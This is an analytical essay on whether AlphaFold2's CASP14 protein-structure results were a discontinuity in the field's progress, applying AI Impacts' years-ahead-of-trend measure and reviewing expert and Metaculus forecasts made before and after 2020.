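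AlphaFold2 might also have had useful templates, since 48% of the 38 difficult targets had distant relatives among the known structures. Those relatives had diverged so far that even the most similar known structure rarely scored above 50 against the target on a measure like GDT_TS. AlphaFold2's model was closer to the target than the best template on all 38, and the other groups' top models were closer than the template on 35. By 2020, copying a distant relative was therefore no longer anyone's main way to get a good model.

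### Did a few good results flatter the average?

AlphaFold2's mean score of 88.0 is lower than its median of 92.4, so the outliers were mostly poor results. A few exceptional results could not have raised the median this far, because 58 of the 92 domains scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70, by DeepMind's count using the best of its five models.

Choosing the best of AlphaFold2's five models for each target made little difference to its score. The average GDT_TS was 87.3 for all five models, 88.0 for the one DeepMind ranked first and 88.8 for the best one. The gap between the first-ranked and best models was therefore 0.8, compared with 4.5 among groups working on hard targets at CASP11. AlphaFold2 was consistently accurate, and its error estimates were good enough to identify its better models.

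Not all of CASP14's 96 scoring units were independent, because about a fifth came from two large RNA polymerases (enzymes that copy DNA into RNA) from viruses that infect bacteria. A method that happened to suit such enzymes would have gained an undeserved advantage. But AlphaFold2's scores on the nine parts of one polymerase listed by Jumper and colleagues averaged 85.4, slightly below its overall mean, so those parts did not inflate the result.

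Human judgement also contributed. DeepMind entered as a human group, and its researchers intervened when the system's confidence was low. AlphaFold2 scored 44.0 on T1033, a fragment of an RNA polymerase, when they gave it only the fragment's sequence. Its score on the fragment rose to 85.7 when they gave it the enzyme's full 2,180-residue chain, because the longer sequence brought in many more related sequences. CASP had also released the full sequence as a target, so every group could have tried this.

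Jumper and colleagues calculate that all such interventions raised the average score of the first-ranked models by 1.14 points, from about 86.9 to 88.0. The team also improved the system during the contest by training it on longer stretches of protein. When they reran every target with the final automated version, the gain from the interventions was only 0.01 points. T1064, which has the widest gap in the table above, was one of the few targets on which the researchers intervened substantially, so it is not the best example of what the automatic system could do in summer 2020.

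AlphaFold2 scored below 70 on five of the 38 difficult targets. Two were NMR structures, and the other three were parts of larger assemblies in which neighbouring chains determine the shape. One of the NMR targets, T1029, was also one of the two on which another group beat AlphaFold2. But researchers later reanalysed the experimental data, and their new structure agreed with AlphaFold2's model at a GDT_TS of 89.

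### Could the answers have leaked?

Before they knew who had submitted the models, some of the assessors considered whether one group had cheated. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas and colleagues recall an online meeting in August 2020 at which the assessor Nick Grishin said that group 427 had either come close to solving the folding problem or cheated somehow. Group 427 turned out to be AlphaFold2.

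Lupas's group proposed a test that nobody could cheat on, because the structure was unknown. For almost a decade the group had held X-ray data from T1100, a receptor in the membrane of a microbe, without being able to solve its structure. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to build an image of a protein, but crystallographers can often supply it from a sufficiently similar model, a technique called molecular replacement. AlphaFold2's model scored about 80 and was accurate enough to solve the structure. The next best models, at about 55, had the right overall fold but differed from the true structure in too many places for molecular replacement to work.

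Pereira and colleagues then tried the technique on 32 sets of crystal data and solved 31 with AlphaFold2's models. Of these, 26 needed no changes to the model, four needed trimming, and one worked only when the assessors used a single domain. T1100 was one of the four, and it worked in this automated test only when the program had cut the model down to 20–25% of its length, so "solved" does not mean that the whole model was right. But the test does not depend on GDT_TS, and a leaked structure cannot explain the T1100 result because none existed.

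### Did the whole field move?

Other groups also improved. The organisers drew a second CASP14 trend line without AlphaFold2, and it lies well above the CASP13 line. A third line, for automatic servers only, is about level with the best models from any group at CASP13. DeepMind did not enter a server, so academic groups and other companies had brought their publicly available tools to roughly the standard that won in 2018.

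Pereira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the runner-up, Baker's group, whose updated deep-learning system, trRosetta, had better median accuracy than AlphaFold1 had at CASP13. AlphaFold1 did not take part in CASP14, so this compares results on two different sets of targets. Kinch and colleagues compared about 50 leading entries, including one program that had not changed since CASP13, an older server from Baker's group called Robetta. It was at the opposite end of their performance scale from AlphaFold2.

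The size of the gain depends on the CASP13 baseline. Using the 62 that Kinch and colleagues quote, the total gain on difficult targets was 22.6 points, of which other groups achieved 4.5 and AlphaFold2 added 18.1. Using the 65.7 on CASP's website, the total gain was 18.9 points, with less than one point from other groups. The second comparison understates the field's progress, because the 65.7 uses the best model submitted for each target, while the CASP14 figures use only first-ranked models. Neither baseline covers exactly the same kinds of target as the CASP14 average, so these data support only a rough estimate of about 20 points.

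Progress outside DeepMind was also uneven. The best contact predictions, which had improved quickly from 2014 to 2018, were no more accurate at CASP14 than at CASP13, perhaps because researchers had turned to predicting distances. Excluding AlphaFold2's models, the side chains in the best models had not become more accurate since CASP12, and backbone accuracy improved by less than in either of the two preceding rounds. Without DeepMind, CASP14 would probably have looked like a slowdown after two unusually good rounds.

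## Does the jump count as a discontinuity?

AlphaFold2 was probably between one and five years ahead of the trend that free-modelling accuracy had followed since 2014. A discontinuity is usually defined as a jump at least ten years ahead of the trend. Some calculations reach ten years, but only by including the stagnant years before 2014 in the trend or by giving extra weight to the last few points below a perfect score.

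### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

The ten-year definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI might improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, so they looked for abrupt improvements in the history of other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last revised substantially in April 2020, a discontinuity is progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolating the earlier trend. They measure it in years:

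years ahead of trend = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous value

In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of trend. The researchers call 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything over 100 a large one. They also judge whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. An advance can be decades ahead of the best guess and still be unsurprising if the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to support a confident guess.

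The earlier yearly rate is hard to choose. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers pick the period that seems to represent the trend, assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly look otherwise, and average the progress between the first and last points of that period. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then became steep, they may compare a 1992 advance only with the progress since 1967. They generally wait for two fast steps in a row before starting a new trend.

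AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in 21 case studies, ranging from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. One was the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts overstate how common discontinuities are.

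The 21 cases don't include protein structure prediction, but two of them concern AI. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or for AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012.

### AlphaFold2 against the trend from 2016 to 2018

The calculations from here on apply AI Impacts' formula to CASP scores, and none of the results are AI Impacts' own. The simplest uses the average free-modelling scores of 52.9 at CASP12 and 65.7 at CASP13. For CASP14 it uses AlphaFold2's median of 87.0 on the hardest targets, from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

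- Earlier rate: (65.7 − 52.9) / 2 = 6.4 points a year
- Advance at CASP14: 87.0 − 65.7 = 21.3 points
- Years of progress at the earlier rate: 21.3 / 6.4 = 3.3
- Years ahead of trend: 3.3 − 2 = 1.3

To be ten years ahead of the earlier trend, AlphaFold2 needed to make twelve years of progress in two. Its gain of 21.3 points meets that threshold only if the earlier rate was below about 1.8 points a year (21.3 / 12). A large discontinuity requires an earlier rate below 0.21 points a year.

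These inputs aren't directly comparable because the two earlier scores are means of the best models from any group, while 87.0 is one group's median. Using a median makes AlphaFold2 look better, but the earlier rounds also benefit from combining the best models of all groups. Two better-matched sets of figures give similar results.

One estimate of the jump compares mean scores. AlphaFold2's first-ranked models averaged 84.6 on the 38 difficult targets, 18.9 points above the previous mean of 65.7, which puts AlphaFold2 1.0 year ahead of the trend. This estimate is probably a little low, because the 65.7 uses the best models from any group, while the 84.6 uses only AlphaFold2's first-ranked models. However, the 38 targets also include some borderline ones, which may push the estimate up.

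The other set uses the best team's median score in each round. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, an annual survey of AI from Stanford University, charts this series, and Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* republishes it for 2006 to 2020. AIhub gives figures that appear to follow the same definition: around 40 in 2016, under 60 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020. If the 2018 score was 60, the rate was 10 points a year and AlphaFold2 was 0.7 years ahead. If it was 58, the rate was lower and the jump larger, so AlphaFold2 was 1.2 years ahead.

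In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that mean GDT_TS would reach about 85 in 2022, two rounds later, if the trend including AlphaFold1 continued. AlphaFold2 reached that level in 2020, one round earlier than he projected.

All of these estimates depend on only two earlier average scores, and each round has different targets. Suppose unrepresentative targets made each of those averages three points too high or too low. If the 2016 average was too low and the 2018 average too high, the true trend was slower and AlphaFold2 was about five years ahead of it. If the errors were reversed, AlphaFold2 was exactly on trend.

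### The effect of the ceiling

GDT_TS can't go above 100, which limits how far ahead of trend any result can be. A perfect score at CASP14 would have been a gain of 34.3 points, or 5.4 years of progress at 6.4 points a year. Subtracting the two years since CASP13 leaves it only 3.4 years ahead of trend. No possible score would have counted as a discontinuity on this scale and baseline, so the actual figure of 1.3 years is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks.

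One way around this is to measure how much error remains. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, using the share of images it labelled wrongly and the logarithm and inverse of that share. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend on all three measures.

The equivalent for CASP is the shortfall from 100, which fell from 47.1 to 34.3 to 13. On a plain scale, cutting the shortfall from 40 to 20 counts twice as much as cutting it from 20 to 10. The two cuts count equally on a logarithmic scale, because each halves the error, and the second counts twice as much on an inverse scale.

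The logarithmic calculation runs as follows:

- Earlier rate: ln(47.1 / 34.3) / 2 = 0.159 a year
- Advance at CASP14: ln(34.3 / 13) = 0.970
- Years of progress at the earlier rate: 0.970 / 0.159 = 6.1
- Years ahead of trend: 6.1 − 2 = 4.1

The table gives the years ahead of trend for all three scales and all three sets of figures.

| Scores in 2016, 2018 and 2020 | Plain GDT_TS | Logarithm of shortfall | Inverse of shortfall |
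|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: 52.9, 65.7, 87.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Means: 52.9, 65.7, 84.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Best team's median: 40, 60, 87.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

AlphaFold2 barely qualifies as a moderate discontinuity on the inverse scale, and only with two of the three sets of figures. This result is fragile because the inverse scale magnifies small differences near the top, where errors in the experimental structures also matter most. Replacing 87.0 with 84.6 reduces the discontinuity by three years, although the two scores describe nearly the same performance.

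The logarithmic scale seems the most reasonable of the three because it allows for the last points being harder to gain than the first, without letting them dominate. But the result depends on the assumed ceiling, and experimental error puts the real one below 100. A ceiling of 95 raises the jump from 4.1 years to 5.2. A ceiling of 90, the limit that the organisers inferred from earlier rounds, raises it to 7.9, and one just under 89 raises it past ten. The jump grows without limit as the assumed ceiling approaches AlphaFold2's own score. A ceiling of 90 is hard to defend for individual proteins, since about 30% of the free-modelling targets in CASP14 had a model above it. It is easier to defend as the best possible average for a set of targets with so many low-resolution structures.

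An exponential curve, which AI Impacts tends to fit when the shape of a trend is ambiguous, would make little sense here because the score cannot exceed 100. The average score grew by 24% from 2016 to 2018, and growth at that rate would bring it to 81.6 in 2020 and 101 in 2022. AlphaFold2 would be 0.6 years ahead of that curve.

### A stricter score

By 2018 the best groups were getting many folds right, so GDT_HA, which uses tighter distance cut-offs, had more room for improvement than GDT_TS. If AlphaFold2's main advance was in getting the details right, it should be further ahead on GDT_HA than on GDT_TS.

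The jump probably counts as a discontinuity, though we can only roughly estimate its size. AlphaFold2's median GDT_HA on free-modelling targets was about 80, while the two strongest rivals had medians just over 40. The runner-up also did better than AlphaFold1 had at CASP13, so AlphaFold1 probably scored about 40 at most, and the gain from AlphaFold1 to AlphaFold2 was probably about 40 points.

The rate of improvement from 2016 to 2018 is less certain. The best team's median GDT_TS in 2016 was around 40, and GDT_HA usually runs 10 to 20 points lower, so its GDT_HA was probably 20 to 30. The best score reached 40 in 2018, a rise of 5 to 10 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold2's 40-point gain would have taken four to eight years instead of two, which puts it two to six years ahead of the trend.

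AlphaFold2 would be ten years ahead on GDT_HA only if scores had previously risen by less than 3.3 points a year, which would require a 2016 score above 33. A score of 33 would be only about seven points below the 2016 GDT_TS. That gap is smaller than usual but possible, since AlphaFold2's own median GDT_TS and GDT_HA differ by about seven points. GDT_HA therefore gives the better case for a discontinuity, but on these figures AlphaFold2 still falls short of ten years.

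A user who needs a model above some minimum accuracy would see a sharper change than either average shows. At CASP13, only a few small difficult targets had a model scoring above 80, while at CASP14 75% of the free-modelling targets reached at least that score. Some of the largest jumps AI Impacts found have a similar explanation. The first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 was 351 years ahead of trend for the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but they could not affect that record until one could fly far enough.

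### Which years make up the earlier trend?

The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of scale, because free-modelling scores were flat for a decade and then rose quickly. AlQuraishi's post gives the relative size of the gains but not their size in points, so the earlier scores have to be estimated. The estimates below assume that the leading group gained the same 12.8 points at CASP13 as the best models overall. His ratios then imply scores of about 39 from 2002 to 2012, 40 in 2014 and 53 in 2016. The table shows how far ahead of the trend a score of 87.0 would be for each baseline.

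| Period taken as the earlier trend | Points a year | Years ahead, plain GDT_TS | Years ahead, logarithm of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 2014–2018 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 2012–2018 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 2012–2016 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 12.7 |
| 2002–2018 | 1.7 | 10.6 | 25 |
| 2002–2016 | 1.0 | 19 | 49 |
| 2002–2012 | About 0 | No finite answer | No finite answer |

The flat decade alone is useless as a baseline. A rise of one point over those ten years would put AlphaFold2 211 years ahead on the plain scale, while a rise of five points would put it 41 years ahead. The change of targets between rounds can easily move an average by that much, so whether the jump looks moderate or large would depend on noise.

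There is a reasonable argument for including the flat years in the trend along with the faster ones. Progress had come in bursts before, and the early burst ended in the plateau. After CASP7 in 2006, Moult and colleagues wrote that changes between successive rounds had often been modest, although cumulative progress was very impressive. In 2018, AlQuraishi saw no real reason to believe the new trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Someone who gave equal weight to the recent rate of 6.4 points a year and the long-run rate of 1.7 would have expected about 4, which puts AlphaFold2 a little over three years ahead of that forecast on the plain scale.

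The argument for starting the trend in 2014 is stronger. The rise from that year had a known cause, the new contact-prediction methods, and similar gains appeared where templates were available. CASP reports that the accuracy of template-based models improved twice as much from 2014 to 2018 as it had from 2004 to 2014, which is five times the earlier yearly rate. A forecaster in 2018 who included the flat decade in the average would have ignored a speedup that was visible in both categories.

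AI Impacts' own rule also supports using the recent baseline. CASP12 and CASP13 were two fast steps in a row, so a researcher following the rule would have started a new trend before assessing CASP14. Applying the formula round by round puts the break earlier, at CASP12. The score rose by about 1.4 points in total over the twelve years to CASP11, then by 12.8 points at CASP12. That puts CASP12 about 106 years ahead of trend, nominally a large discontinuity. AlphaFold1 only just qualifies as a discontinuity, at 10.6 years ahead of the 2002 to 2016 trend, and AlphaFold2 does not qualify because it is 1.3 years ahead of the new trend.

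The figure of 106 is no more reliable than the others that depend on the flat decade. A gain of three points over those twelve years, instead of 1.4, would reduce it to 49. It still suggests that anyone looking for a break in this series should look at 2016 as well as 2020.

High-temperature superconductors show how the same rule can give the opposite result. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and the highest known such temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. A new kind of material in 1986 was 26 years ahead of trend, and a related one in 1987 was 140 years ahead. The 1987 material followed only one fast step, so AI Impacts still compared it with the old, slow trend. If it had followed two fast steps, as AlphaFold2 did, it would have looked much less remarkable.

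Whether the jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on which data points an analyst includes. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* describes a longer series covering targets of all kinds, in which the best median rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, stagnated, and then reached 92.4 in 2020. The early pace was 1.6 points a year. If the stagnant rounds are left out because they set no records, reaching 92.4 at that pace would have taken 20 years from 2002, and AlphaFold2 was about two years ahead. If they are counted, and the best median was still 60 in 2018, the average rate since 1994 falls to 0.54 points a year and AlphaFold2 was 58 years ahead. The true figure is lower than 58 because scores rose at CASP12 and CASP13.

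Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed the usual linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed a hyperbolic curve, which becomes ever steeper. CASP has too few data points since 2014 to choose between a straight line and a steepening curve, and a steepening curve would have made AlphaFold2 less surprising.

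### Is AlphaFold1 part of the trend or part of the break?

In the table, every baseline that ends in 2018 includes AlphaFold1. Including it is right for testing whether AlphaFold2 was a surprise given everything known in 2018, but less suitable for testing whether DeepMind's arrival broke the trend, because AlphaFold1 raised the rate of improvement against which AlphaFold2 is judged.

If AlphaFold and AlphaFold2 count as one advance, the gain is measured from CASP12 and comes to 34.1 points in four years. At the 2012–2016 rate of 3.6 points a year, that gain would have taken 9.6 years, so the advance came 5.6 years early. It came 1.3 years early at the 2014–2016 rate of 6.4 points a year, and about 30 years early at the 2002–2016 rate. For the advance to be ten years early, the prior rate must now be below 2.4 points a year. This is easier to meet than the previous threshold of 1.8, but still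 well below any rate the field achieved after 2014.

A different comparison uses only the progress that other groups made over the same two years. Their best models rose from about 62 to 66.5 on difficult targets, or 2.25 points a year. AlphaFold2 was 18.1 points above them, so they would have needed another eight years to catch up at that pace. This measures DeepMind's lead over other groups, so it doesn't have to agree with the estimates of how far ahead of trend AlphaFold2 was. It is also very sensitive to the starting score. Using the 65.7 from CASP's website instead of 62 cuts the other groups' progress to 0.4 points a year and lengthens the lead to 45 years.

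In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi writes that one method had very rarely dominated CASP as thoroughly as AlphaFold2 did. He says the top groups, particularly Baker's and Zhang's, were often close in performance, and the only real exception he could name was AlphaFold1.

### What holds under most of these choices

With 100 as the ceiling, AlphaFold2 is not a large discontinuity on the plain or logarithmic scale against any baseline that includes the progress made at CASP12. Against the slowest such baseline in the table, 2002 to 2016, the jump equals 19 years of progress at the earlier rate on the plain scale and 49 years on the logarithmic scale. On the inverse scale the same baseline gives about 134 years, but that figure combines the flat decade with the scale most sensitive to small differences near the top.

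The jump would also be hard to call robust in AI Impacts' sense. Most of the calculations that reach ten years rely on the decade of stagnation, either alone or combined in a single line with the rapid progress after it, and no single line fits both periods well. The 2012–2016 baseline avoids the flat decade and still gives 12.7 years on the logarithmic scale, but it has only three data points and averages one nearly flat round with one fast round. The remaining calculations depend on the inverse scale or a low ceiling, and use only two earlier data points.

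But AlphaFold2 was ahead of trend in every version above except the one that assumes three-point errors in exactly the directions that weaken the case for a discontinuity. Its gain of about 20 points was also the largest between any two rounds with comparable free-modelling scores. The gains at CASP12 and CASP13 were about 13 points each, and each was more than the field had gained in the decade before 2012.

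## What did experts and forecasters expect before 2020?

Before CASP14, several specialists thought groups would soon predict the overall fold of most proteins, but accurate detail seemed much further away. The clearest written projection, by AlQuraishi, was that free-modelling scores would reach about 85 in 2022. AlphaFold2 reached that level two years earlier. AlQuraishi later said he had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, which would make AlphaFold2 about eight years early.

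The second figure is less reliable because it comes from memory. People who know how something turned out often misremember what they had expected, and those who praise an achievement tend to stress how unlikely it seemed.

### Forecasts from before CASP14

Protein structure prediction had a history of premature optimism. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas and colleagues recall that new methods in the early 1990s seemed to bring rapid and often decisive progress. Some of the apparent successes may have come from researchers who already knew the structures they were predicting. The first CASP showed how poorly the methods did on proteins whose structures the predictors had not seen, and the second was only a little better. The *New York Times* headlined its 1997 report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0". An assessor joked that failure could no longer be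 guaranteed, and one organiser told the paper that the results were encouraging "but still a very long way from anything that could be useful".

Cautious forecasts proved more accurate for about two decades. According to Lupas and colleagues, some researchers wondered during the plateau after CASP5 whether anyone would ever solve the protein structure prediction problem. A specialist who expected little from the next round in 2010 therefore had evidence for that view.

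Expectations rose once contact prediction began to work. After CASP11 in 2014, the organisers expected growing sequence databases to bring many more targets within reach over the next few years, which is roughly what happened. Before the 2018 round, CASP's *13th Community Wide Experiment*, the organisers' call for participants and targets, expressed hope for "even more spectacular progress" in conventional modelling, building on the contact predictions of CASP12, and promised surprises, "as always". Such calls are naturally optimistic, and this one did not predict a specific score.

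Some researchers were more confident, and Crow reported in *Go with the fold*, an undated *Chemistry World* feature that seems to predate CASP14, that they thought the problem "could be solved pretty soon". He traced the change to CASP11, when David Baker's group started to get its predictions almost right, and wrote that the field had been on the brink of abandoning the contest until then. Judging by the scores, CASP11 was less decisive than this suggests, since contact prediction clearly succeeded on only two free-modelling targets that year. "Pretty soon" is too vague to count as a successful forecast, but it shows that by then some specialists no longer thought a solution was remote.

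The organisers went further in their 2019 report on CASP13, judging that the new methods had essentially solved the problem of predicting the overall fold of a single protein chain, provided that enough related sequences were known. This was a year before CASP14, so AlphaFold2's correct folds can't have surprised them much. The same reasoning doesn't apply to its accuracy in detail, because none of these statements gave a date for reaching that.

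### AlQuraishi's projection

AlQuraishi made the most specific forecast in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, published just after the December 2018 meeting. He extrapolated the free-modelling trend, including AlphaFold1's result, to a mean GDT_TS of about 85 in four years. He wrote that people could at that point call the problem solved "in terms of gross topology", meaning the overall fold.

He did not expect the trend to continue by itself. He said it needed new conceptual breakthroughs, and that waiting would not help because new protein structures, unlike the data in other areas of machine learning, were not appearing at an increasing rate. Over the longer run, the rate did increase. According to a user's essay on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, 2,938 structures were added to the Protein Data Bank in 2000 and 15,436 in 2020. But the yearly number rose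 roughly in a straight line, far more slowly than the sequence databases grew, so his doubt that more structures alone would sustain the trend was reasonable.

AlQuraishi also thought people might have left CASP13 "a bit too optimistic". This suggests some of his colleagues expected faster progress than he did, although few seem to have published a numerical forecast.

His post separated several problems that people often lump together and gave a different outlook for each. The table's right-hand column uses his later figures for AlphaFold2's errors, from *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, and the assessors' mean score for difficult targets.

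| Problem | AlQuraishi's view in December 2018 | AlphaFold2 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fold | Very good for perhaps 30% of cases and reasonable for another 20%; something like a solution "conceivable within ~5 years" | Mean GDT_TS of 84.6 on difficult targets |
| Detail to about 1 ångström where a drug binds | Unclear whether the field had made any detectable progress | Error over all atoms, side chains included, below 1.5 ångströms for a quarter of targets and below 2.1 for half |
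| Structure from one sequence, without an alignment | No real progress; possibly 20 years away | Not attempted, since AlphaFold2 uses alignments |
| The process by which a chain folds | Very far from solved | Not attempted |

AlphaFold2 did not test the last two forecasts. The first was close, and its forecaster had said there were compelling arguments both for and against the trend continuing. He was least accurate on detail, although the errors in the table are averages over whole proteins and don't directly measure accuracy where a drug binds.

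After CASP14, some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 post as a correct prediction. AlQuraishi rejected the credit: "I most certainly had not!" AlphaFold2's score of 84.6 on difficult targets did almost exactly match the 85 he had calculated for 2022. But his calculation assumed that the trend would continue, and he then said he had no real reason to believe it would. The 85 was therefore an extrapolation of the trend rather than a statement of what he expected.

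In the second post, he wrote that he had expected the field to reach a median RMSD of 4 ångströms by 2022, which he considered about right judging by the next best group's results at CASP14. AlphaFold2 reached 1.6 ångströms in 2020. He had not expected that accuracy until the end of the decade, and might have said that it would require physics-based methods such as simulating the motion of the atoms.

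He also said that in 2018 he had expected "nailing" the details, with scores above 90 for most targets, to take another ten years, though he had not written this forecast down at the time. AlphaFold2 passed that mark two years later.

There is good reason to believe this recollection, since it makes him look less prescient and fits his 2018 post, where he noted that scores on the stricter GDT_HA were much further from a solution. But his memory of the written forecast had shifted a little within two years. He originally forecast a mean of about 85 if the trend continued, and later described this as speculation that the median would be between 70 and 90 at CASP15, without the condition. His memory of an unpublished forecast could also be wrong, perhaps by a few years.

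Before the CASP14 scores became widely known, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and assumed that this meant a median GDT_TS of about 80. He reasoned that DeepMind had repeated its CASP13 performance by doing in two years what he had expected to take four. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never expected to see science move so fast. Even with the advance hint, his guess was about 20 points short of a perfect score, about 2.6 times the actual shortfall of 7.6.

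AlQuraishi explained his mistake by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering problems. In engineering, experts know which pieces have to come together, so the uncertainty is mainly about resources. In science, nobody knows how to solve a problem until someone does, which might take a year, a decade or a century. He had thought he understood protein structure prediction well enough to estimate how fast it would progress, but it turned out to be easier in some ways than he and his colleagues had assumed. If he is right, the sensible forecast in 2018 was a wide range of dates, because nobody knew enough to name a single year such as 2028.

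### Why AlphaFold1 did not prepare people

DeepMind had already surprised specialists once, at CASP13. AlQuraishi titled his 2018 post "What just happened?" after a question another researcher asked him at the meeting, and most of the academics he spoke with felt the same way. Much of their surprise was that a newcomer with a team of about ten had beaten groups that had worked on the problem for decades.

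He says researchers first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight. By his account, they were then relieved to find that its ideas were not radically different from what most of the field was thinking, and later slightly belittled the result by attributing it to the resources of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. Anyone who explained the result that way would have had little reason to expect a much larger step in 2020.

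The CASP13 scores also suggested that the next improvement would be modest. Lupas and colleagues considered AlphaFold1's performance there "more incremental than transformational" and wrote that "no one was, therefore, prepared" for AlphaFold2. AlQuraishi agreed that AlphaFold1 had been within the usual expectations of academic progress, though faster. He reasoned the same way when he guessed 80, assuming that DeepMind would repeat its earlier lead.

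No known forecast from before 2020 predicted an accuracy like AlphaFold2's at CASP14. It would be too strong to say that no one expected such a result, though, because the CASP organisers had said that the fold problem was essentially solved for many proteins, and some researchers thought a full solution was near.

### Surprise after the result

The strongest evidence of surprise dates from before the announcement. The assessors suspected cheating, so they tested AlphaFold2 on T1100, a protein whose structure nobody knew. Lupas and colleagues wrote their account of this later, but T1100 was part of CASP14. The assessors probably would not have gone to this trouble if they had expected the result.

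Statements from the announcement are weaker evidence, because the speakers had an achievement to celebrate. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), quotes Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, as saying that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". This is the largest claim of surprise from a prominent scientist, but DeepMind chose the quotation, and it does not specify who those people were or what they would have predicted. Ramakrishnan is known for determining structures by experiment, not for predicting them.

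In the same announcement, John Moult, who co-founded CASP and has worked on the problem for much of his career, spoke of "wondering if we'd ever get there" after so many stops and starts. His doubts more likely date from the long plateau, when Lupas and colleagues say that others had them too. They don't show what he expected just before CASP14, since he had co-written the 2019 report that described the fold problem as essentially solved for proteins with enough known relatives. In Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Moult called the result "a big deal" and said that "in some sense the problem is solved". Both comments are about the result's importance, and he could have said the same of an advance he had expected.

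Lupas, one of the assessors, called the results "astonishing" in Fortune (2020). He had more direct experience of the change than most, because AlphaFold2's models let him solve T1100 in half an hour. He and his colleagues later asked whether the problem had been too hard for the human mind to solve without machine learning. That question would have been strange in 2019, when academic groups were still making steady gains, and it suggests that AlphaFold2 had greatly changed how hard they thought the problem was.

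*Has the problem of protein folding been solved* (2020), posted on the blog Why Evolution Is True the day after the announcement, makes a more specific claim. Before the contest, according to the post, the general belief was that AI would need at least ten years to become about as good as experiment, and it took less than two. The post doesn't attribute that belief to anyone in particular. Its figure matches the ten years that AlQuraishi remembered, but this is weak confirmation.

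The table compares how early AlphaFold2 was according to each of these statements.

| Expectation | When and how it was stated | Expected date | How early AlphaFold2 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean free-modelling GDT_TS of about 85 | In writing, December 2018 | 2022, if the trend continued | 2 years |
| Something like a solution for the overall fold | In writing, December 2018 | Conceivable by about 2023 | Up to 3 years |
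| Scores above 90 for most targets | From memory, December 2020 | About 2028 | About 8 years |
| AI about as good as experiment | Second-hand, December 2020 | At least ten years, not under two | At least 8 years |
| The advance as a whole | Ramakrishnan, November 2020 | Not stated | "Decades" |

The rows with weaker evidence show a larger surprise. This is partly because the first two rows concern the overall fold, while the next two concern near-experimental accuracy, which everyone considered harder. But hindsight and celebration may also have exaggerated the later figures, and no written source from before 2020 supports "decades".

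Even the eight years that AlQuraishi remembered is more than the one to five years by which AlphaFold2 was probably ahead of the recent trend. Both figures can be right because he doubted that the trend would last. Experts who had lived through the plateau had reason to discount two good rounds, so the result surprised them more than it would have surprised someone who simply drew a straight line through the scores since 2014. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold applies to trends, not opinions, but an eight-year gap would also fall short of it.

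### Questions on Metaculus

Forecasting websites could in principle show what people expected without relying on memory, because they record probabilities as they change. Metaculus has a question that would be ideal for this, on whether there will be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031. A listing from October 2025 puts the probability at 99%, but that is almost five years after CASP14, and the listing shows neither the question's criteria nor when it opened. The probabilities from shortly before CASP13, shortly before CASP14 and just afterwards are missing, so the 99% doesn't show whether forecasters had anticipated AlphaFold2 or only learned about it afterwards.

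The other question, Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), opened on 8 December 2021, a year after the jump, and was about CASP15 in 2022. Its 127 forecasters gave a 90% chance that an Alphabet company would win. It resolved "No" on 13 December 2022.

The likely reason is that DeepMind did not enter. The user who wrote the Metaculus essay had foreseen this possibility and gave only a 40% chance. They expected Alphabet to win if it entered, but put the odds of that at about 50/50. They reasoned that DeepMind had already gained the publicity it could get from CASP, and that Alphabet had just started a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, so its next demonstration might be an application that CASP did not test. They also thought CASP might drop its general category now that models sometimes rivalled experiments.

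The difference between 90% and 40% comes mostly from that assumption. Alphabet's chance of winning is its chance of entering multiplied by its chance of winning if it entered. The essay's figures imply that the second chance was about 80% (0.4 / 0.5). To reach 90% overall, the other forecasters had to be at least 90% sure that Alphabet would enter, even if they thought it was certain to win once it did. They seem to have extrapolated DeepMind's dominance and paid too little attention to whether the company still had a reason to compete.

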